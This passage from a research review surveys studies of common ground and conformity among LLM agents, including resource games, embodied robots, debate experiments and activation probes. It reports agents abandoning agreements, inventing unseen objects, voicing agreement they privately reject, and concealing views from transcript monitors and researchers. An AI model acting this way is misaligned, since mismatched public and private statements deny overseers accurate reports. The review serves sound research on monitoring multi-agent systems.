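All these results assume that both parties are talking about the same event. As Aaronson notes, people with a common prior would even assign the same probabilities to each reading of an ambiguous sentence, but real people's priors differ.

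Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people differ in what they mean by common words. They collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for animals and politicians. They then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, and estimated how many such groups exist in the population with a statistical method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They found that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings, and that participants tended to overestimate how many other people shared theirs. The participants did not discuss the words, so the study can't show whether a conversation would have exposed the differences, but someone who assumes that everyone means the same thing by "penguin" has little reason to ask what others mean.

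AI agents can fail in the same way. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed", but they are working in different time zones. Nothing in the exchange looks wrong. Asking about time zones would have prevented the mistake, but Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models sought clarification less often than people do, according to *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026).

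Poelitz and colleagues add that more grounding acts would be weak evidence of common ground on their own. A model may pick up its partner's name for an object just because words tend to recur in text, without any shared plan. They therefore judge common ground by whether a person and a model solve a puzzle together. Several recent experiments on pairs of AI agents take the same approach.

### Pairs that do worse than one agent alone

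Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents play a game in which both buy from one stock of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent has projects the other cannot see, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents send up to five messages each, then submit their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, neither scores. Yao and colleagues ran 720 four-round games, covering every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

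The researchers tested pairs of agents only on scenarios in which each model, working alone with both sets of projects in view, had found the best joint plan at the first attempt. Pairs reached the best joint plan in 70 percent of rounds when their goals were fully compatible, but in only 33 percent when their goals conflicted most. Although 82 percent of games included at least one optimal round, pairs that had found a decent plan often stuck with it when a better one was available.

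Pairs with conflicting goals earned 63 percent of the best possible joint score when they could talk, compared with 18 percent when they could not. But agents did not always keep their agreements. In some rounds, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the proposer then worked out a new order from scratch as though it had never made the proposal. In others, the proposer noticed a more profitable order and switched to it.

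The remaining gap might exist only because the agents had not told each other enough. Yao and colleagues tested this with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, by describing both agents' projects in each agent's instructions.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
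| Rounds in which the agents misread each other's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Improvable plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

This comes close to testing what a perfect check on shared information could achieve. The agents almost stopped misunderstanding each other's projects, but they dropped agreements about as often as before and reached the best plan no more often. A language model assigned the labels in the third and fourth rows, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators on a sample of 40 rounds. Its labels are reliable enough to trust a fall from 37.5 to 1 percent, but not a difference of one percentage point.

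The agents kept describing their projects to each other in 61 percent of rounds, even though both already had the descriptions. Perhaps they had the information without treating it as shared, like Fred and Barney after Betty's separate emails. But telling a partner something it already knows can also be a sensible way to establish it as common ground, so we can't tell from the figure alone why the agents repeated the descriptions.

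Yao and colleagues suspect that the agents failed to retrieve their agreements when they placed their orders. They studied only behaviour, so this is a guess, and they say future work should separate such lapses from deliberate defection. Activations could help with this. A probe might show whether the agent still represents "I take six stone" when it writes its order, and an experimenter could then strengthen that representation to see whether the order changes.

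Similar agents did not necessarily work together better. When their goals conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini earned 80 percent of the best joint score, while two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68 percent and two copies of Sonnet earned 64 percent. Copies of one model presumably represent things in much the same way, but they still ordered too much of the same material.

### Coordinated, but about what?

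Some pairs of agents stop getting in each other's way without coming to share a view of the situation. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested this in a simulated house, where a four-legged robot and a humanoid carried out instructions such as putting two toys side by side and then moving them to a shelf. Each robot started in a different room and kept its own map of the objects it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on things, so the robots often needed each other.

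Silent robots controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action on the same object at 94 percent of the steps where both had to decide, and they completed 71 percent of tasks. Letting them send messages, each of which used up a turn, cut duplicate actions to below 2 percent but also lowered task completion to 53 percent. When messages didn't use up a turn, completion fell further, to 41 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern, with completion dropping by 37 and 5 percentage points respectively. All three models are old, so the size of the drop may not be a good guide to current agents.

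To see whether the robots' pictures of the house had converged, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared the objects each had seen or heard about. For two sets of objects $B_0$ and $B_1$, they computed

$$\frac{|B_0 \cap B_1|}{|B_0 \cup B_1|},$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Silent robots scored 0.92, since both had explored nearly everything. Robots that paid for their messages scored 0.67 for what they had seen and only 0.51 once the calculation included what they had heard, although hearing about objects ought to bring the sets closer. The reason was that about two thirds of the objects they mentioned were ones neither had seen. Some were inventions, and others were things a robot expected to find. With those left out, messages raised the overlap by 0.19.

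The measure adds an object to the listener's set as soon as the speaker mentions it, but never to the speaker's own set, and it doesn't check what either robot believes. An invented object therefore counts as a difference between the robots even if both now believe it exists. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a roughly similar case, a failed task in which both robots came to believe they had finished a job that nobody had done. This common ground was false, but comparing the robots' activations might well have shown a close match, and only checking the house would have revealed the error.

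Mentioning unseen objects isn't always harmful. In the task with the two toys, one robot told the other where to put the second toy, and two of the four things it named counted as objects neither robot had seen. The pair completed the task, whereas silent robots completed a third of it.

### Can an agent use what it has acknowledged?

An agent that writes "got it" should be able to use the information later. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests this using two collections of human conversations. In one, two people describe the rooms they are moving through and try to find each other. In the other, pairs compare slightly different pictures. The researchers wrote 400 questions that identify something indirectly, for example by asking for the colour of the sofa in the second house "I" visited. The conversations mention several sofas, so a model can't answer by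 searching for the word, and it also has to keep track of which speaker "I" is.

People answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly in a validation study. None of the five open-weight models, which ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters, got above 50 percent across all the question types, even when given the whole conversation. The models often merged what the two speakers had said, and a model that loses track of who said what can't tell common ground from information that only one speaker has.

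The models in this test were reading other people's conversations, so the results don't show that a model fails to use what it has itself acknowledged. The models were also small by current standards. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty with larger groups. Three people each saw one side of a Lego structure and together told a fourth how to build it. Language models that received a record of everyone's words, gestures and actions struggled to work out what the group jointly believed. A monitor that only reads the transcript would face the same task.

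### The case for improving dialogue first

Many of these failures can be fixed without looking inside a model. Alice can settle the coin problem by saying what she saw, and an agent can write "2 PM in which time zone?" Designers could tell agents to pass on their evidence as well as their conclusions, which would add a few words to each message and leave a record that anyone can read.

When Mohapatra and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B worked examples of each question type and told it to keep the speakers' contributions separate, its accuracy rose from between 20 and 46 percent, depending on the question type and the collection, to between 36 and 62 percent. Reinforcement learning on invented conversations had a similar effect. But when they used the same kind of training to teach the model to write its own record of the common ground, accuracy fell, and without a fixed template it fell nearly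 to zero. Rewarding only the final answer gave the model little information about which records were good.

Another remedy is to add an agent that slows the others down by questioning their assumptions. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained such agents in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. In one of their tasks, a group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The cards show A, 4, D and 7. The extra agent asks whether turning over the 4 would reveal anything about vowels. The group realises that it wouldn't and correctly settles on A and 7.

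Nath and colleagues compared six ways of training the questioner. The method designed for this purpose produced the most accurate card choices. In a second task, about weighing blocks, it left groups with a final common ground of size 8.3, against 3.9 to 5.8 for the other methods, when the groups were instructed to rework the questioner's suggestions. In the ordinary setting, without those instructions, it scored 5.1, behind two of the others. All the participants were copies of GPT-4o playing roles, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other groups.

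İnan and colleagues propose building such habits into the system itself. Asking for clarification would be one of an agent's available actions, to be chosen whenever the agent is too unsure what its partner means. A claim would enter the group's shared memory only after one agent had presented it and the others had accepted it, and each agent's private notes would stay separate. This would give agents a version of the public record that commitment theories of common ground require. It would not catch the 2 PM mistake, because neither agent in that example doubts the time zone.

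The abandoned agreements in the resource game are harder to classify. One obvious fix would be to have each agent restate the deal just before it places its order. Yao and colleagues recommend this kind of support but did not test it. If agents then kept the deal, this failure could be fixed without a probe. If they restated the deal correctly and still broke it, their messages would no longer explain their actions, and there would be a better reason to look at their activations.

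## When AI agents agree in a discussion, do they agree in private?

A transcript may not show what agents agree on, because their public messages don't always match the answers they give when asked separately in private. Researchers have found agents that went along with a view they privately rejected, and agents that adopted a view without ever endorsing it in the discussion.

Psychologists found both patterns in people first. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer, and many participants repeated it. *Believed but Not Said* cites this as public compliance without a change of mind. Herbert Kelman used the term internalisation for private acceptance, when a person takes on the view as their own. Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that minorities change what people think in private more than what they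 say. Compliance leaves a group with stated agreement that its members don't hold, while a persuasive minority can leave it with most members having come to the same answer but few having told the others.

### A false answer that spreads in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, ten copies of a language model discuss one factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the ten are told to argue confidently for a particular wrong answer. The others have ordinary personas, such as teacher or librarian, and are not warned. Each agent speaks once per round and sees the last five rounds. After every round, each ordinary agent also answers the question privately, in a separate call. Another language model labels the private answers as true or false, and each public message by whether it endorses, rejects, hedges on or ignores the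 false claim.

The researchers tested six models, none of them among the strongest now available, on 143 questions from three datasets. When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6 percent of agents gave it in private at the end. When one agent pushed it, 44.8 percent of the other agents did, and when three pushed it, 60.5 percent did. In the discussions with three agents pushing it, the other agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 percent of the turns they took after hearing it, but endorsed it in their messages in only 19.7 percent of those turns.

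One agent, Grace, heard three others insist that van de Cappelle was born in Orchies. She privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. During that round, she remarked in the chat on how many agents had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer, and asked what explained the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript would think she was undecided. If another ordinary agent had also switched to Orchies without saying so, the two would have had no way of knowing that they agreed.

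The freedom not to answer in an open chat doesn't explain much of the gap, because agents whose private answer was true rejected the false claim in 61.9 percent of their turns, while those whose private answer was false endorsed it in only 34.3 percent. Some agents could have changed their minds between speaking and answering in private, but that doesn't explain much either. Agents that gave the false answer both before and after a round still hedged on or ignored the claim in 57.6 percent of their turns. The labels are less reliable because implicit endorsements are easy to miss in free conversation, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

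A more serious concern is that the private question told agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have answered "Orchies" as a summary of the chat. The researchers therefore took a sample of the questions, rebuilt the agents' inputs from saved logs, and asked again in different words.

| What the question asked for | Ordinary agents giving the false answer at the end |
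|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion (original wording) | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes, with permission to disagree | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own earlier messages made anonymous | 53.9% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, only 9.1 percent of the agents with a false answer returned to the true one, and 86.4 percent kept the false one. If they had only been summarising the discussion, most should have returned to the true answer. Hiding which messages were their own made no difference, so they were not simply trying to stay consistent with what they had said. They could also distinguish the group's answer from their own, since 13.7 percent of those that said the group had settled on the false answer gave the true one as their own. The results varied by model. Asking for its own view lowered Gemma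 4's rate of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 percent but left Mistral Small's almost unchanged.

Agents that endorsed the false claim publicly were more likely to adopt it privately. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8 percent of those that endorsed the false claim gave it as their private answer afterwards, compared with 1.8 percent of those that corrected it. The endorsement may not have caused the switch, since an agent that was already unsure of the true answer would be more likely both to endorse the false claim and to switch to it.

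### Agreement that follows the tone of the instructions

Agents can also express more or less agreement in a discussion without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions with no correct answer, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each agent first answered alone. At each later turn, it replied to another member under a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (test each position and don't agree without a substantive reason) or no tone instruction. It also recorded how much it agreed with that member's message and its current answer to the survey question. The other members saw only the reply.

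Qian analysed these debates in five layers:

| Layer | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agreement the agent reports | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | Whether an outside model sees the same level of agreement in the text | The same label for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the agent's answer changes from one turn to the next | Changes in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
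| D | How probable two open-weight models make their current answer | Rises from 92.1% to 95.5% for one, and from 96.3% to 96.9% for the other |
| E | Whether the last answer matches the first | Matches in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Layer B shows that the tone affected what the agents wrote, not only which box they ticked. But stated agreement can be true even when an agent's answer does not change. In one exchange, both agents completely disagreed with the statement about boys and girls from the start, and they argued about the reasons. One challenged two of the other's reasons but still reported strong agreement. The other conceded both points and kept its answer.

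Layer D detects some of this movement. When the two agents kept disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier position at 5.81 out of 7 after reading the other agent's argument, compared with 6.74 after reading neutral filler text of about the same length. The other model's ratings, Inkling's, barely changed.

Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. The share of recipients who replied that they leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 percent, but the share who changed their answer rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. But when an agent strongly agreed with an objection to its own view, it switched its answer in 55 percent of cases in committees of mixed models and in every case in the other committees, though each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. A monitor would learn more from such concessions than from the general level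 of agreement in the transcript.

### Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

Even when an agent's answer does change during a discussion, the others may not have caused it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. They then took 1,040 of the questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question. Each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

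- self-reflection, in which it reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer
- stance only, in which it saw the other agents' answers
- full reasoning, in which it saw their answers and their explanations

Call the first answer $a^{(0)}$ and the later ones $a^{(\mathrm{sr})}$, $a^{(\mathrm{so})}$ and $a^{(\mathrm{r})}$. Hao and colleagues count a case as strict conformity only if

$$a^{(\mathrm{sr})} = a^{(0)}, \qquad a^{(\mathrm{so})} \neq a^{(0)},$$

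and $a^{(\mathrm{so})}$ is an answer that another agent had given.

| Pattern | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer without seeing the others' | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Keeps its answer alone, but takes another agent's after seeing answers only (strict conformity) | 960 | 18.5% |
| Changes only after reading the others' reasoning, and takes one of their answers | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changes | 1,687 | 32.4% |
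| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Only 960 of the 2,436 changes in the stance-only condition, or 39 percent, meet the stricter definition, so that condition alone could lead someone to overestimate the other agents' influence. Even 960 may be too many, because the agents reconsidered alone only once, and an agent that kept its answer then might have changed it on another try. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. GPT-4o's rates don't generalize to other models. When reconsidering alone on the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

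*Believed but Not Said* includes a comparison that serves a similar purpose. Its groups almost never arrived at the false answer when nobody argued for it, so agents changing their answers without pressure could not alone account for the 60 percent who arrived at it.

### Public agreement without private change

In other experiments, agents conformed as Asch's participants did. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in discussions of a proposed rule, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts for 16 of them included reasons to oppose the rule in private, a statement that most people seemed to support it, and the goal of fitting in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these opponents made supportive or neutral public statements.

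The prompts account for much of this result. Without the remark about other people's support and the goal of fitting in, the figure was still 52 to 92 percent, but the prompt still described the opinion as a private belief, which may itself have suggested keeping quiet. YS also checked the agents' private views before the discussion, so some agents could have changed their minds during it and been sincere in their public support.

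In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. At every turn, each agent gave a public response and an off-the-record one, based on the same conversation. Without added pressure, the first agent's two responses differed about 3 percent of the time. When the prompt gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing, for instance because it owed something to a sponsor, they differed about 40 percent of the time. One agent explained off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" out of regard for its sponsor, but that the evidence for promotion was still too weak. This rate varied by model, from about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

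An agent may say one thing in a discussion and another in private without being under pressure to conform. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, questioned GPT-3.5 agents with assigned nationalities before and after group debates. Lone dissenters who kept their private opinion had often voiced a different one in the debate, 73 percent of the time according to the paper's table and about half according to its text. But the same table gives 84 percent for groups that had agreed from the start. Those agents had no opposing majority to give in to, so GPT-3.5 may just have been inconsistent.

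Agents can also misjudge how much agreement there is. After the discussions in YS's experiment, opponents running on three of the models estimated that 42 to 66 percent of the group privately opposed the rule, but 80 percent did. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting such mistakes helps. Four agents decided separately whether to approve, block or defer a case. The agents then read comments that hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote, and accuracy fell in all nine models, in the worst case from 77 to 29 percent. The researchers had written the comments to mislead, so the agents' poor guesses about each other partly result from the design. When the researchers showed each agent the others' private decisions, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to the right decision in 95 percent of the cases where it had abandoned that decision, and Llama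 3.1 8B did so in 62 percent.

Disclosure worked less well in YS's discussions, where it came from a participant. When one agent announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposed, open opposition rose sharply in 25 percent of scenarios for GPT-4o, compared with 48 percent when the agent only voiced its own concerns. Neither message ever had this effect for Kimi-K2.7. Agents may have good reason to trust the system's record more than another agent's claim about a poll. They may also follow whichever majority they see last, and in *Phantom Consensus* the private majority was usually right.

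### Which set-ups produce which mismatch?

Psychologists distinguish normative influence, which comes from wanting to fit in, from informational influence, which comes from treating other people's answers as evidence. This distinction fits the experiments fairly well. Agents complied without changing their private answers when their instructions gave them a social reason not to speak up, along with an opinion or a professional role. In *Believed but Not Said*, the agents had nothing to lose by disagreeing, the questions were often obscure, and an agent could mistake another's confidence for knowledge. But these experiments differ in many other ways, including when the researchers asked for the private answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that few studies of conformity in language models deliberately vary whether an answer is public.

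The choice of model cannot fully explain the differences between experiments, because results for the same model also vary. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest rate of false private answers in *Believed but Not Said*. In YS's discussions, it conformed in public 92 percent of the time when it had an assigned opinion to hide. But in the experiment by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, its public and off-the-record answers differed in only about 13 percent of cases under pressure.

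Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured compliance and acceptance in the same groups. Their withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate $a$ is the share of those cases in which the agent's private answer in that round also matches the majority's. The rate $\gamma$ is how much more often agents facing dissent switch from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse.

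Suppose almost everyone in a group is wrong. Each round multiplies the small share of agents who are privately right by about

$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The group loses the agents who go along with the majority and come to accept its answer ($ca$), and gains those whom open dissent corrects. The correct minority grows only if

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If agents comply but never internalise the group's view, $a = 0$ and $c^* = 1$, so the group can recover as long as some dissenters speak up. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, the group recovers only when agents withhold dissent less than a fifth of the time. Compliance therefore does more lasting damage when agents go on to internalise the view.

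Both rates depend on the set-up. Agents withheld more dissent when instructed to value cohesion than when instructed to be honest. They withheld least on a task where each agent's private clue ruled out one option, giving the agent a clear reason to object. Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent but internalised more, and switching off their reasoning lowered internalisation.

Mansuri and colleagues' agents had to post a recommendation every round, and their model doesn't account for an agent like Grace, who privately accepts an answer but avoids stating it. Requiring each agent to state its answer would be an easy way to expose such cases, although it might also push agents to comply.

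### The limits of asking in private

The wording of a private question affects the answer. In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, agents that had seen nothing new changed 8.8 percent of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider.

Whether an agent can see its own earlier answers may matter more. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 45.9 percent when the input contained only the question, and 93.0 percent when the input also included the model's own stated answer. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer at all. This may help explain why Qian's agents held firm while those in *Believed but Not Said* did not. Qian's agents could always see their first answers. In *Believed but Not Said*, the agents' first private answers never entered their memory, which held only the last five rounds of a chat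 in which others kept repeating a falsehood.

Agents in *Believed but Not Said* came to believe the false answer only in a limited sense, because the discussion didn't change the model itself. Before the discussion, only 0.2 percent of private answers were false, and a fresh copy asked without the chat would presumably do as well. An agent's private answer helps predict what it will say or do next with the same messages in its context. Finding out whether it would act on the false answer in a different context requires a separate test.

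Promising confidentiality doesn't remove the audience either, since the researcher still reads the answer. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that their off-the-record responses are not a privileged view of what an agent believes, and Mansuri and colleagues are equally careful about their private answers. Language models are trained on many stories in which people confide doubts in private, so a model may express doubts because the prompt sets up a similar scene. An agent that hides something from the group could also hide it from the researcher. Asking more private questions would only produce more answers of the same kind. Activations are a different kind of evidence. Ni and Zou found that agents that had given in still represented a premise of their original answer, but those activations also depend on the visible messages.

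## What do an agent's activations show when it gives in to the majority?

An agent that drops a correct answer to join the majority may write the same message whether the others convinced it or it merely went along. Ni and Zou looked for a difference between these cases in the activations of four open-weight language models. In three of them, agents that stated the majority's wrong answer still represented a fact that their own correct answer depended on and that nobody in the conversation had mentioned.

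### Why not read the answer itself?

When an agent gave in and stated the majority's letter on a multiple-choice question, Ni and Zou first searched its activations for the letter it had chosen before. Their readout ranked that letter first in only about 6 percent of these agents. In a separate check, a coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer, so the researchers knew that the two letters differed. There, it ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the readout missed every known mismatch, the low rate among agents that gave in doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

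Three other studies found that a wrong answer displaces the correct one partway through Llama 3.1 8B, at nearly the same depth in the model's 32 layers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a user's wrong opinion before each question and found that the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added wrong hints to medical exam questions, and the answer hinted at by a "Board-Certified Physician" overtook the correct one at layer 17. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed the model three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. They traced the effect to layers 14 to 18 by replacing activations under this pressure with activations from a run without it.

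Joswin and colleagues describe the correct answer as erased. They trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to activations on prompts with one. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent in the late layers, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four letters. So the probes were finding the hinted letter where they used to find the correct one, but the knowledge behind the correct letter could have survived elsewhere.

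One of Ni and Zou's own examples suggests that a model can change its conclusion while keeping its premises. Asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, the model correctly worked out that the urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate, whether or not it was given a hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. Their second experiment looks for premises like these.

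### A question with an unstated step

The new questions take two steps, like the one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Ni and Zou call the unstated entity in the middle, here Spain, the bridge. The test goes as follows:

1. The agent completes the statement alone. Only agents that get it right, here with Madrid, continue.
2. Three peers each state the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The researchers wrote these messages, so the peers play the part of the actors in Asch's experiments.
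3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again.
4. The researchers save the activations at the last position before the agent's new answer begins.

Rome is the correct answer to another question of the same kind, which has Italy as its bridge. A third question supplies a control entity unrelated to the conversation, such as Egypt. Spain, Italy and Egypt never appear in the text.

Most of the questions came from an existing collection of 45,595 two-step statements. Ni and Zou used only those for which a model could complete each step separately and both together, which left 3 to 9 percent, depending on the model. They used one set of facts to choose which layers to read and which types of question to use, registered their hypotheses, and then tested them on facts with different bridges.

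Few agents gave in on questions like the Sagrada Familia example, and in three of the models none did. The results come mostly from questions about people and universities, such as which country contains the city where a given person was born.

### How the two lenses work

Ni and Zou read the bridge with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Both lenses score every token from $h_\ell$, the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the tokens are then ranked, with 1 for the highest score. The logit lens computes the scores as $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$, as if layer $\ell$ were the last.

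The logit lens can be wrong because a middle layer may store information in a different form from the last layer. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and $W_U$ used the first as the score for "Spain" and the second as the score for "Italy". If a middle layer held $(1, 3)$, the logit lens would put Italy first. But if the later layers usually swapped the two numbers, the model would usually end up with $(3, 1)$, which favours Spain.

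The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of a tiny change to the $j$th number at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the $i$th number at the last layer and position $t'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The lens then multiplies $h_\ell$ by this average before scoring the tokens. In the two-number example,

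$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and Spain comes first. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt would mix what the vector generally disposes the model to say with how the model is using it in that prompt. The average also includes positions after $t$, so the lens can pick up words the model might say later as well as the next one. This helps it show "Spain" when the next word is "Madrid". But the lens has to use one fixed matrix to approximate all the remaining layers in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this matrix to the best possible linear readout and describes the errors that arise because the model is not linear.

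Gurnee and colleagues also showed that models use some of what the lens reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the spider component of the activations for the ant component, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to write, so researchers have to look for unstated steps in earlier layers.

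### From ranks to a score

Let $B$ be the set of layers that Ni and Zou chose in advance for a model. An agent's score is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell\in B}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(\text{bridge})\le 100]-\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(\text{control})\le 100]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is called hit@100. With eight layers, an agent whose lens readings put Spain in the top 100 six times and Egypt once would score $5/8$, or about 0.63. For names of several words, Ni and Zou take the first token of each main word and keep the best rank.

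They then average the scores over agents. An average of 0.22 could come from a minority of agents in which the bridge ranks high in every layer, or from many agents in which it ranks high in a few layers, so it does not mean that 22 percent of the agents represented the bridge.

### What agents that gave in still represented

| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Bridge score of those agents | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score of those agents |
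|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, agents that gave in still represented the original bridge well above the control in the first three models. Llama's score of 0.03 is statistically distinguishable from zero but negligible. The logit lens gave at most 0.06 for any model. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on the earlier set of facts, which biases the comparison in its favor. Gemma is a fairer test because they chose its layers without considering the logit lens. Its scores were 0.24 with the Jacobian lens and 0.05 with the logit lens.

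The bridge scored lower when the agent gave in than when its peers agreed with it on the same questions. The score fell to 89 percent of its value with agreeing peers in Qwen3.5-4B, 52 percent in Qwen3.6-27B, 28 percent in Gemma and 6 percent in Llama. The signal is also fairly faint. If the bridge has to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. Without a cut-off, the Jacobian lens still ranks the bridge above the control on average in all four models. But the logit lens does so too, about as well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma.

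Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer. The bridge scored 0.21 in Gemma, 0.40 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.16 in the larger one. When a peer merely mentioned the wrong answer and the agent kept its own, the scores were 0.03 or less. Outside the capital questions, an answer such as "Italy" fits many birth cities, so an agent could not deduce which one was behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that the agents had worked out the peers' premise.

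The peers were only text, so they had no activations to compare with the agent's. If they had been real agents, a check for common ground that looked only for overlap might have reported a match because it found the peers' bridge in the agent that gave in. It would have missed that the agent still represented a premise for a different answer.

Whether agents gave in also depended on which step the peers got wrong. In one variant, the peers stated the correct bridge but erred at the second step, for example by saying that the landmark is in Spain and then naming the wrong capital. Hardly any agents gave in, except in Gemma, where 24 percent did. When the peers stated a wrong bridge, 52 percent of Gemma's agents and 97 percent of Llama's gave in. So stating a premise helped most models when the premise was right, but did not by itself protect agents from error.

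### What changes when the agent can't see its earlier answer?

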